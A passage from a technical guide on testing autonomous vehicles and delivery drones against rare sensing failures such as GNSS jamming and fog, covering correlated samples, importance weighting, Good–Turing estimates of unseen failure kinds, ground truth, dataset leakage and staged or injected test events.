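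All these calculations also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) argues that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Chambers goes further and holds that changing a single line of code is enough to do so. Strigini accepts that the assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case, because evidence that would be insufficient even if nothing changed is certainly insufficient in practice.

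Strigini and colleagues have also questioned RAND's starting point, which excludes everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include earlier evidence. The assessor states only a few beliefs that this evidence can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits them. In the paper's example, this reduces the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. But if 43 people die during the driving, the same method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

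*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists conservative Bayesian inference among the three most common methods in the field, with significance testing and software reliability growth models. It warns that growth models, which track and predict failures over time, cannot be assumed trustworthy in advance. The reduction in testing from conservative Bayesian inference is only as reliable as the earlier evidence, and for rare sensing failures much of that evidence would have to come from tests like the 60 jamming cases.

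### Why frames are not events

A camera that takes ten frames a second records 100 images during a ten-second encounter with fog. All of them show the same pedestrian in the same fog. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the images don't amount to 100 separate tests.

The correlation within an event, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if outcomes within an event are no more alike than outcomes from different events, and 1 if every frame in an event has the same outcome. The sum of m outcomes, each with variance σ², has a variance of mσ² plus m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by mσ², the variance for independent frames, gives the design effect:

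D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,200 frames from 12 events, the average number of frames per event, m, is 100. If the correlation between frames from the same event, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect, D, is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, and the effective sample size is 1,200/50.5, or about 24. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of the frames. Treating the frames as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 6 points.

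Doubling the camera's frame rate produces 2,400 frames but leaves the effective sample size at about 24. Recording 12 more events raises it to about 44, even if the team keeps only ten frames from each of the 24 events, for a total of 240.

The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't belong in the rule of three. We also can't estimate ρ from the outcomes if no frame shows a failure. Counting events is safe, and the definition of pₖ requires it. Twelve events without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 22% (3/n is a little too high for such a small n). Counting all 1,200 frames as tests would give a bound of 0.25%, which is far too low.

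Events can also be correlated. Jamming tests on the same day at the same site share a transmitter, terrain and often a receiver. If 60 tests come from six days, ten a day, and the correlation within a day is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 60 tests provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. With only six days, any estimate of the correlation is unreliable. A simple precaution is to calculate one score per day or per event, whichever is the larger independent unit, and base the uncertainty on how much those scores vary.

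### Converting results to deployment frequencies

An enriched test set has the wrong proportions by design, so its overall failure rate is not the rate to expect in service. Importance weighting corrects for this. If P(x) is the probability of case x in service and Q(x) is its probability in the test set, each case receives the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate in service is then

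p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the test ended in failure and 0 if it did not. Suppose a team runs 100 fog tests at three levels of severity:

| Severity | Tests | Failures | Share of events in service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 0 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 30 | 3 | 9% | 0.3 |
| Severe | 20 | 8 | 1% | 0.05 |

The raw failure rate is 11%. The weighted rate is (3 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.05) / 100, or 1.3%.

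Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the sample. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 61 here. The approximation ignores the outcomes, so it can't identify where the uncertainty lies. In this example most of it lies in the mild tests, even though none of them failed. By the rule of three, 50 clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to 6%. Since mild fog makes up 90% of events, that could add more than five percentage points to an estimate of 1.3%. The team has put so many of its tests into severe fog that it knows too little about the common case.

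Including too few severe events in the test set is worse than including too many. If only one of the 100 test events were severe, but severe fog made up 20% of events in service, that one event would have a weight of 20. The effective sample size would fall to about 22, and changing the event's outcome would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. If the test set contained no severe events, no weighting could correct for their absence.

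*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights test results by P/Q, the ratio of a case's natural frequency to its frequency in testing, and requires this ratio to be known and to stay below a fixed limit. A team can guarantee a limit of 10 by drawing at least a tenth of its tests at their natural frequencies. Engineers can't apply these weights to failures that a search algorithm found in simulation unless they know how likely the search was to pick each case. They can apply the weights to a different operating environment only if the chance of failure in each kind of case is the same there.

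Even a good estimate of p leaves the event rate, which is often the larger source of error. If the two estimates are independent, their relative errors combine approximately as

(relative error of λp)² ≈ (relative error of λ)² + (relative error of p)²

If a rate of one jamming event per 10,000 hours is estimated from four events in 40,000 hours, its relative standard error is 1/√4, or 50%. If 12 of 60 tests end in harm, the estimated probability of harm, p, is 20% with a relative standard error of 26%, and the combined error is 56%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the combined error only to 51%, so the team would do better to spend the money on interference monitoring.

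The same problem affects the bound from 60 clean tests. Four jamming events in 40,000 hours are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Using that rate raises the bound on jamming's contribution from 5 to about 11 per million hours. The higher bound accounts only for the error from counting few events. Jamming also clusters in time, so last year's rate could be wrong by much more.

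The event rate and the probability of harm must also use the same definition of an event. If a monitoring network counts every faint burst of interference, but the tests use only strong jamming, multiplying the two will greatly overstate the risk.

### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

The sum for H includes only the classes that someone has thought to list. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good and Turing developed while trying to break the Enigma cipher, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

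P(new) ≈ N₁/n

The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about N₁/n, where n is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a log contains 200 events and 40 kinds appear once each, that chance is about 20%.

This works because 40 of the 200 events in the log are the only one of their kind, so an event removed at random has a 40 in 200 chance of having no match among the other 199. The next event is in almost the same position relative to the 200 already in the log, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

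The figure covers all unseen kinds together, so the 20% could represent one fairly common condition the team happened to miss or thousands of very rare ones. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes this total from the probability of each unseen kind, which needs a different calculation. Testers may also want to know about conditions they have seen too rarely to test properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to these by setting a minimum amount of data for each condition.

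The answer also depends on how finely the team divides events into kinds. Almost every event will be new if each combination of jammer, terrain and weather counts as a separate kind, but very few will be if all jamming counts as one kind. For safety testing, it is sensible to treat two events as the same kind only if the same safeguard would deal with both. Li and colleagues suggest a similar definition for failures.

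Their paper also deals with another practical problem. Testers tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when the number is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't account for the extra chance of being misled at each look. Li and colleagues treat testing as a series of bets against the claim that the probability of a new kind of failure is still at least u. In a simple version with u = 5%, the stake starts at 1. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies it by 1.05, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.05. If the claim is true, the stake cannot grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

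After 62 tests with no new kind of failure, the stake exceeds 20 and the testers can reject the claim. The rule of three needs about 60 tests for the same bound, so the freedom to stop early adds only about two tests here. The full method needs more tests because it spreads the stake over many starting times and bet sizes.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The method can also apply to drones, though they are very different from coding agents, because it assumes only that tests are independent draws from the conditions of interest. A team with 200 jamming events and many kinds of failure would probably not be able to certify much.

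### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cars to argue that finding and fixing failures may never make a car safe enough. Each car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and each developer tests for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times in testing, and with luck the developer fixes them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those reduces the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

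The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish between these cars. Both developers record about 1,000 surprises. In the first log, almost every kind appears several times, so the chance that the next surprise is new is close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so the chance is about 99%. A developer can therefore check which car it has if it sorts its surprises by kind instead of only counting them.

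Koopman's example shows what would follow from a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of kinds of event that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. It doesn't establish that real roads have one, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on the slide. In *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that the long-tail challenge has no rigorous definition, and they focus on the rarity of safety-critical events instead.

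Another reply is that surprises with different causes may have the same effect. A jammer, a solar storm and a loose connector can all leave a drone without a satellite position. A fallback that responds to the missing position doesn't need to identify the cause, and a test that removes the position covers causes that nobody has listed. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, Koopman accepts that thinking in broader classes will help, but adds that vehicles also need a way to detect when they encounter a surprise. Detection is harder when a sensor keeps delivering plausible data, as in spoofing.

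Measurements of the overall harm rate also remain valid when the tail is heavy. Waymo's serious-crash rate already includes the effect of every surprise its cars met, whether or not anyone had listed it. But a heavy tail undermines the expectation that fixing the known failures will lower the rate much further. The measured rate applies only to similar conditions, and a larger fleet will still meet more surprises in total. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, notes that very rare events will become visible when the number of vehicles grows tenfold. Li and colleagues add that sampling cannot put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited harm.

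More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that the aim has always been to catch enough rare cases, not all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. Koopman doubts that driverless taxis can yet do this without remote staff. Remote assistance works only if the vehicle detects when it needs help and the assistant understands the situation, has the time and controls to resolve it, and makes few mistakes. The flight director in Zurich had only about five seconds to act and no such controls.

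## Turning recorded events into a test set

A fleet's logs contain many of the events needed for a test, but they don't label where each event starts, what caused it or where the machine really was. Most of the work in building a test set is adding this information.

The example is an invented operator whose delivery drones navigate by GNSS and cameras. They fly from 22 sites in a region where jamming is common and log 10,000 flight hours in a year.

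### From logs to labelled events

The operator starts from its ODD and lists what could degrade each sensor within it. It finds five causes: jamming, satellite signals that buildings block or reflect, fog, low sun and dust. It should finalize this list before anyone searches the logs, or the classes will tend to match whatever events are easy to find there. The list should include conditions just outside the ODD if a drone could meet them by accident, such as fog that forms after take-off.

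Reviewing 10,000 hours of logs by hand is impractical, so software searches for candidate intervals. Useful triggers include a drop in satellite signal quality, a disagreement between the GNSS and camera-based positions, a loss of image contrast, and a pilot taking over. The thresholds should be loose, because reviewers can discard false candidates but won't see any events the search misses. In the example, the search finds 300 candidates.

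Reviewers then check whether a sensor delivered less than the task needed. They reject 70 candidates where it didn't, merge 30 duplicates into other candidates, and can't decide on 20, which leaves 180 events. The 20 unclear cases should stay in the dataset under a separate label, since they may well be harder than average. Kabaoglu and Sariel gave such a label in UAV-SEAD to 141 flights that looked abnormal but fitted none of their classes.

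Each event also needs a cause and a severity, and a weather label is a poor substitute for either. K-Radar, a South Korean driving dataset, labels its 58 recorded sequences by weather. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, sorted the same sequences by how clear the camera image was and found 21 clear, 9 completely obscured and 28 mixed. The label "snow" also covers two causes, snow stuck to the sensors and flakes in the air, and a wiper would fix only the first. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) shows the team's car after a five-minute drive in heavy snow, with snow packed over the front camera and lidar.

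Reviewers should rate severity before they learn how the flight ended. Someone who knows that the drone crashed is likely to rate the jamming as severe, and the test set would then exaggerate the link between severity and failure.

### Ground truth when the best sensor has failed

Ground truth is the correct answer against which testers score a system, such as a drone's true position or the location of every pedestrian. In normal conditions it comes from the best sensor available, usually GNSS for position and lidar for objects, but during an event that sensor may have failed. If the operator scored a spoofed drone against its own GNSS record, the drone would get full marks for following the false position perfectly.

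One solution is to label the recordings using a sensor that the event doesn't affect, but the labels should also be independent of the sensor under test. K-Radar's annotators drew boxes around vehicles and people in the lidar data, and consulted the radar image where bad weather had wiped out the lidar returns. Researchers use K-Radar mainly to test radar detectors. A car that neither lidar nor radar picked up probably has no box, so a radar detector isn't penalized for missing it.

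Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) came close to this ideal in *Boreas Road Trip*, a Canadian driving dataset. They calculated the car's true path from GNSS, inertial sensors and a wheel encoder, without using the camera, lidar or radar. Their software processes the whole recording after the drive, which helps a great deal when the GNSS signal drops out. If the calculated position has drifted by 90 m when the signal returns, the jump shows the size of the error, and the software can correct the path across the entire gap, leaving only errors that varied during it. A drone in flight can't do this, because it has to act before the signal returns.

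The reference position is still less accurate where satellite signals are hard to receive. Its horizontal error stays below 2 cm on many of the drives but reaches 15 cm in a tunnel, and its estimates from two passes along the same city street can differ by 80 cm. Lisus and colleagues publish these figures and exclude the city route from their localisation results, because a good system's error there would be smaller than the reference's. Excluding it is right for scoring, but it removes one of the routes where satellite navigation has the most trouble.

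A team can also return in clear weather and label the scene from the second recording. ACDC, a set of street images, pairs its pictures of fog, rain, snow and night with clear views of the same places. This works for kerbs, lane markings and buildings, but not for a pedestrian who crossed in the fog and was gone by the second visit. Returning also doubles the driving, and the scene may change in between. On the farm route in *Boreas Road Trip*, the vegetation and roadside equipment changed substantially in the month between visits.

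If no sensor or second visit can supply the correct answer for a recorded event, somebody has to reconstruct it by hand. The SPRIN-D Funke Fully Autonomous Flight Challenge, held at Erding airbase in Bavaria, required drones to follow a 9 km course below 25 m without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which estimated its motion from a camera and inertial sensors, then corrected the drift by matching trees and buildings in its lidar data to a height map.

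The team needed the drone's true path to measure the error afterwards, but they had no GNSS record. They estimated the path by correcting the drone's own motion estimate wherever the camera or lidar footage showed a place they could recognise and locate to within 5 m.

Whether 5 m is good enough depends on the comparison. If the errors of the system and the reference are independent, they combine as

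measured² = system² + reference²

On one forest flight of 1,256 m, the measured error was 53 m without the map correction and 7 m with it. Allowing for a reference error of 5 m changes these figures to 52.8 m and 4.9 m. The smaller figure changes proportionally much more, but the correction still clearly reduced the error. On two other flights, the measured error rose slightly with the correction, from 8 to 9 m and from 9 to 11 m, but the reference is too coarse to show whether the correction actually made the error worse.

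The reference's independence is also doubtful here, because between landmarks it follows the drone's own estimate and so shares some of the same drift. The uncorrected error may therefore be larger than it appears. Two earlier test flights with a GNSS reference offer a partial check. The correction reduced the error from 8 to 5 m on one and from 36 to 13 m on the other, which began with a deliberate error of about 32 m.

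Reconstruction by hand is slow. At four hours per event, the invented operator's 48 jamming events would take one person nearly five weeks.

### Labelling what the sensors could observe

Even perfect ground truth doesn't show whether a detector missed a pedestrian because its software failed or because the information never reached the sensors. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases. They rated each object in about 1,400 training frames and 1,300 test frames from K-Radar as fully observable (2), partly observable (1) or unobservable (0), with separate ratings for camera, lidar and radar.

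A pedestrian in thick fog might rate 0 for the camera, 1 for the lidar and 2 for the radar. Better software wouldn't have helped a camera-only detector that missed this pedestrian, but it might have helped a detector with access to the radar.

Two vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, rated the objects using the sensor data and K-Radar's boxes, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refined the ratings. The models also wrote multiple-choice questions, which people with doctoral-level training in computing checked against the sensor data and corrected. At least 97% passed in each group. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models that Yan and colleagues tested, so its scores may be higher because it helped prepare the answers.

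It still answered only 54% of the questions about how well a given sensor could observe an object. On questions about what to do when visibility drops, it chose the right cautious action 99.8% of the time, and most other models exceeded 90%. These high scores offer limited reassurance, because a model could do well on such questions by always choosing caution, without identifying what it was failing to see.

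### UAV-SEAD: 1,396 real drone flights

Kabaoglu and Sariel's UAV-SEAD is the largest collection of real drone flights for studying abnormal behaviour. Its 1,396 logs cover 52 hours and 20 minutes of flight by four-rotor drones in six configurations. The drones flew in warehouses, sports halls and hangars, and less often outdoors. UAV-SEAD has no injected faults, unlike RflyMAD, the next largest collection in their comparison, which has 497 real flights.

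| Anomaly class | Flights | Time marked abnormal | Average per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| External position (such as camera-based tracking) | 197 | 77 min | 23 s |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 min | 20 s |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 min | 16 s |
| Global position (GPS) | 41 | 36 min | 53 s |

Experts found nothing wrong in 900 flights and couldn't classify 141. Another 355 contain at least one of the four kinds of anomaly, and a few of these contain more than one. The abnormal stretches total about two and a half hours, or 5% of the flight time.

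The experts labelled the logs by eye because they had no reliable reference measurements. Motion-tracking cameras can't cover large halls or open country, and any sensor on the drone might have been faulty. The experts instead looked for combinations of signals that made no physical sense. In one log, the estimated sideways position drifts and then jumps back to zero, though the drone hardly tilts. A four-rotor drone has to tilt to move sideways, so the jump must be in the estimate. In another, the thrust and the measured distance to the ground change sharply while the estimated height stays flat, because the Kalman filter had rejected a real change of height as noise. A trigger based only on the estimated height would have missed this error.

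Only a small part of the dataset is useful for testing the loss of satellite navigation. Only 4 hours and 35 minutes of the logs include GPS data, and only 41 flights have a GPS anomaly. The class label doesn't distinguish between interference, reflected signals and a damaged antenna, or indicate how severe the anomaly was. The mechanical class includes weak batteries and failing motors, which aren't sensing problems. The logs date from every stage of the drones' development, so the 5% figure can't be used to estimate how often a finished product would have trouble.

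### Driving datasets for bad weather

Researchers have collected far more bad-weather data on the road. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) reviews the older datasets, *PhyMo* (2026) summarises the original Boreas dataset, and *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) describes a new camera dataset from Virginia.

| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Conditions | Main gaps |
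|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog (2020) | About 13,000 frames from 10,000 km | Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras; lidar; radar | Natural fog and snow | Fog density not calibrated |
| ACDC (2021) | 4,006 images, plus clear counterparts | Camera | Fog, night, rain, snow | About 1,000 fog images; no lidar or radar |
| K-Radar (2022) | 35,000 frames in 58 sequences | Cameras, two lidars, radar, GNSS | Fog, rain, sleet, snow | Weather labels without severity; official split shares drives |
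| Boreas (2023) | 44 drives, over 350 km | Camera, lidar, radar, GNSS with inertial sensors | A year of sun, rain and snow | Repeated routes in one area; no fog listed |
| Boreas Road Trip (2026) | 60 drives, 643 km, nine routes | As Boreas, plus a second lidar on 31 drives | Snow, dust, a tunnel, dense foliage | Reference weakest in the city and forest |
| Gohari and colleagues (2026) | 1.2 million raw frames, 750 labelled by hand | Five cameras | Fog, rain, snow, direct sun, darkness | 30 labelled images per route and condition |

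The sizes of the six sets are hard to compare because a kilometre, a frame and a drive contain very different amounts of independent evidence. All six concentrate on weather, light and terrain, though *Boreas Road Trip* includes a tunnel where the car loses satellite reception for about 50 seconds, an effect similar to jamming.

Fog remains the hardest condition to study with real data. Panwar and colleagues point out that it comes with changes in light and traffic, that researchers can't control its density, and that there is usually no clear view of the same scene for comparison. If a detector does worse in a foggy recording made at dusk, the fog may be only part of the reason. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a new lidar dataset for recovering objects hidden by fog, avoids some of these problems by using artificial fog, but its real recordings cover only nearby vehicles.

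For the newest camera set, Gohari and colleagues began with 1,218,990 frames and labelled only 750. Cutting the driving to and from each route left 849,795 frames, and keeping two frames a second instead of ten left 156,345. From these, they labelled 30 by hand for each of 25 combinations of route and condition. Thirty images of fog on a motorway may all come from one drive, in which case they show a single event.

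### Events that never reach the dataset

A drone that sinks, burns or loses power may leave no log, so a collection of logs over-represents the flights that ended well. During one SPRIN-D flight, a faulty WiFi card restarted the winning drone's onboard computer, and such a fault can cut a recording short. Starting from the list of take-offs instead of the list of logs corrects this bias.

Suppose 3 of the invented operator's 48 recorded jamming events ended in harm, or 6%. Six more flights are on its take-off list but have no log. If all six met jamming and ended in harm, the figure would be 9 out of 54, or 17%. The operator can narrow this range by transmitting a short status record throughout each flight, but this uses bandwidth, and strong jamming may block the transmission too. A crash-resistant recorder doesn't depend on transmission, but it adds weight.

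Triggers introduce another bias because they find only the kinds of event they were designed to find. Running two different triggers helps estimate how many events both miss. Suppose that, of the 48 jamming events, the signal-quality trigger found 36 and the position-disagreement trigger found 24, with 12 in common. The first trigger found half of the events that the second one found. If it finds half of all events, there were 72 in total, including 24 that neither trigger found.

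This calculation assumes that the triggers work independently. Both probably detect strong jamming more easily than weak jamming, so the true total is likely to be higher. Events that neither trigger detects can be found only by reviewing randomly chosen stretches of unflagged flight. With 24 missed events in 10,000 hours, a reviewer would have to check about 400 hours to find one. The operator can shorten the review by concentrating on places and times with known interference, provided it records how it chose them.

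Bad weather is also under-represented because operators avoid going out in it. The easiest remedy is to log every cancelled flight with the weather at the time, which at least shows how much is missing. Collecting the sensor data itself requires deliberate trips into bad weather. Paek and colleagues collected most of the bad-weather frames for their K-Radar dataset in Gangwon, the South Korean province with the most snow. Such trips need extra staff and safety precautions, and they distort how often each condition appears in the data, so K-Radar can't be used to estimate how often Korean drivers meet snow.

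Researchers sometimes remove the worst events after collecting them. *CenterRadarNet* (2023), a paper on a radar-based detector, leaves out four K-Radar sequences in which the lidar and front camera were completely blocked. The reason was practical, since K-Radar's boxes depend on lidar, but a car would rely on its radar most in those conditions. Keeping such sequences requires ground truth from another source. If that is too expensive, researchers should at least report that the detector was not tested on them.

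### Keeping the test set separate

If one of two neighbouring frames from a drive goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the system is tested on nearly the same image it trained on. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training data. K-Radar's official split has a similar problem, because drives are cut into pieces and pieces of the same drive appear in both sets.

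*Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) measures detectors on this split and on a stricter one that keeps whole sequences together. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. One standard detector scored 49.0 on the official split and 24.7 on the stricter one. For pedestrians, its score fell from 39.1 to 0.5. A shortage of training frames doesn't explain the drop, since the stricter split has more of them. The two test sets differ, so harder test scenes may account for some of the drop.

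ObsDriveBench uses K-Radar's official split. This doesn't affect models that never trained on K-Radar, but it makes it harder to interpret the 66% that Yan and colleagues' own trained model scored on single-sensor observability. Gohari and colleagues kept their 750 labelled images out of training but trained on other frames from the same recordings, some of which may be only half a second from a labelled image. Training raised their detector's average precision from 34 to 50, and part of that gain could come from training on footage of the same roads.

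Separating whole drives isn't always enough, because cars return to the same streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split by area and compared models trained on each split on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. The models trained on the split by area scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100. Harder test data can't explain the difference, because all the models were tested on the same scenes. A baseline without cameras or lidar, which can't recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

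The location of the losses supports this explanation. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training data had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data and tested on recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points there. An earlier study that also left out Pittsburgh found no drop for another model and judged memorised locations an unlikely explanation, but part of its test used re-rendered views instead of recorded ones.

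Splitting by area can also skew the test set, because areas differ. In the new NAVSIM split, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes instead of 33.5%. In a compact area, it may be impossible to keep the training and test data fully apart. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset from a 10 km district, assigns each survey path entirely to either training or testing, yet 35% of the test path still lies within 5 m of a training path. Publishing that figure lets other researchers judge how much the overlap might affect the scores.

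Automatic checks can help but won't find everything. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that looks for near-identical images on different sides of a split. In an interview study, *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), engineers mention data recorded at the same location while driving in different directions. A similarity check could miss those images because they look different, but a coordinate check would catch them.

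The invented operator therefore assigns whole sites, putting 13 sites with 108 events into the training set, 4 sites with 30 events into a validation set for tuning, and 5 sites with 42 events into the test set. If one jammer affects two sites on the same day, both sites go into the same set. If the drones' software has not been trained on these logs, and nobody has used them to adjust its thresholds, all 180 events can serve as test data.

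### Documenting and freezing it

The documentation should let an outsider repeat every decision. It should include the triggers and their thresholds, the reason for each exclusion, the estimated error of the ground truth, and the assignment of sites. It should also give the probability of selecting each kind of interval, which is needed to convert the results to natural frequencies.

The operator then freezes the set. It stores a digital fingerprint of the files, so that any later change can be detected, and issues corrections only as a numbered new version. It must also limit how often developers see the score. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that repeated evaluation leaks information even from a test set that developers never see. Suppose 20 versions of the software would each succeed in 80% of such events. If their failures were unrelated, the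 luckiest version would score about 91% on the 42 test events. Real versions share many failures, so the effect would be smaller, but choosing the top scorer still favours lucky versions. Limiting access slows development, and developers have to use the validation set for everyday comparisons.

Here is the finished collection by cause and severity, with the number of events in the test set in brackets. All the figures are invented.

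| Cause | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 30 (7) | 14 (3) | 4 (1) | 48 (11) |
| Blocked or reflected signals | 34 (8) | 12 (3) | 2 (0) | 48 (11) |
| Fog | 16 (4) | 9 (2) | 3 (1) | 28 (7) |
| Low sun | 24 (6) | 8 (2) | 2 (0) | 34 (8) |
| Dust | 14 (3) | 6 (2) | 2 (0) | 22 (5) |
| Total | 118 (28) | 49 (12) | 13 (2) | 180 (42) |

If a drone comes through all 42 test events unharmed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for this mixture is about 7%. For jamming alone, the 11 events give a bound of 24%. The single severe jamming event gives a bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative. The 7% bound assumes that events at the same site are independent. If they were so alike that each site counted as only one event, the five sites would give a bound of 45%.

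Three of the severe cells are empty, and the operator should report them as untested instead of reporting only a total. Moving more sites into the test set would help a little but leave fewer for training. Waiting for more severe events is impractical because the five test sites produced only two in a year, and at that rate collecting 60 would take 30 years.

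## Staged, injected and simulated events

The hypothetical operator can't wait 30 years for 60 severe events, so it has to produce them. It could jam a real receiver, fill a hall with fog, corrupt the recording of a normal flight, rebuild the flight in a simulator, or create the scene with a generative model. Each method preserves less of the physical event than the one before.

| Substitute | What is real | What the tester controls | What is missing |
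|---|---|---|---|
| Open-air jamming trial | Radio waves, receiver, vehicle, terrain | Transmitter, power, timing | Other places and unexpected signals |
| Fog or rain chamber | Droplets and sensors | Density, lighting, targets | Distance, speed, sky, traffic |
| Injection into recorded data | The original scene and sensor noise | Type, timing and strength of the fault | The physics of the fault |
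| Full simulator | The software under test | Everything | Whatever the programmers left out |
| Generative model | The footage it learned from | Scene layout or description | Guaranteed physics, measured severity, reliable labels |

### Open-air jamming trials

Jamming satellite navigation outdoors requires official permission because the signal can also reach aircraft, ships and phones. *The S-ICDF Dataset* (Wielenberg, Heublein and colleagues, 2026) gives Jammertest in Norway as an example of the extensive campaigns that real recordings typically require. Norwegian public authorities have run this trial since 2022 on Andøya, an Arctic island. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) reports that research institutes and companies studied various live jamming and spoofing signals there in 2024.

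A trial like this tests the whole chain from antenna to steering, and the team can vary the severity of the jamming simply by driving towards the transmitter. In open country, closing the distance from 3.2 km to 1 km raises the jammer's received power by 10 dB, for example from 40 to 50 dB above the satellite signal. For the evenly spread jammer in the earlier calculation, that change lowers the effective signal quality from about 33 to 23 dB-Hz. Hills and buildings alter how received power changes with distance, so the team still has to measure the signal at the receiver.

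The main limitation is that all the events come from one region in a few days. A team that brings one receiver for a week will collect many hours of jamming but few independent events. The satellite geometry is also unusual because GPS orbits reach only 55° north and Andøya is at 69°, so GPS satellites never pass overhead there.

### Fog chambers and weather machines

A fog or rain chamber is a closed hall or tunnel where nozzles spray droplets while sensors record dummies and parked cars. The operator can hold the fog at a chosen density and repeat the test with a different camera, which is impossible in natural fog, but the hall is usually too short.

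Suppose a team wants to use a 30 m chamber to reproduce a pedestrian 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 50 m. Contrast depends on the product of fog density and distance, so the team can thicken the fog until visibility is 30 m and place a dummy at 30 m. The dummy keeps 5% of its contrast, as the pedestrian would on the road. But it covers about 2.8 times as many pixels, because an object's area in the image falls with the square of its distance. A detector could therefore find the dummy and miss the pedestrian. The chamber's lamps also light the fog differently from an open sky.

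For *WeatherBench*, Guan, Song and colleagues (2025) used machines to produce rain, snow and then haze outdoors. With a camera on a tripod, they photographed a static scene in each condition and again after it had cleared. Haze came last because it takes longest to disperse. They kept 42,002 of the 50,000 pairs of degraded and clean images.

Artificial haze makes it possible to capture a matching clear view of the scene, which natural fog rarely allows, but the method works only under narrow conditions. Guan and colleagues worked under overcast skies in winds of 0.1 to 0.7 m/s and avoided pedestrians and moving objects. They varied the haze by changing the ratio of water to haze fluid, which doesn't measure visibility. The images are useful for training software to remove haze, but they can't show whether a car would detect someone stepping into the road.

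### Corrupting recorded data

Fault injection adds sensor faults to a real recording, so one clear drive can yield hundreds of degraded versions with the correct answers already known. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues contains 94 injection routines, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults they simulate range from a cracked lens to a radar that outputs old data.

The toolkit lets a user pick a recording and schedule bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. A crack in the lens keeps the same shape throughout a burst, while a passing disturbance gets a new pattern in every frame. Some faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme. The toolkit logs the fault, severity and random seed for each frame, so another team can recreate the test exactly.

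A few routines use physical formulas to set their strength. If a fraction f of a radar's antenna elements fail, the signal changes by 20 log₁₀(1 − f) dB, so losing half of them weakens the signal by 6 dB. Because the severity levels are uncalibrated, Possenti and colleagues say the results show how sensitive a system is and shouldn't be used as safety figures. A team could report that one detector deteriorates sooner than another as the injected rain gets heavier, but couldn't conclude that the first one fails in 30% of real heavy rain.

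The toolkit also processes each sensor separately and applies at most one fault per frame to each stream. To imitate a storm, a user has to schedule matching bursts for all three sensors. The toolkit has no routines for GNSS.

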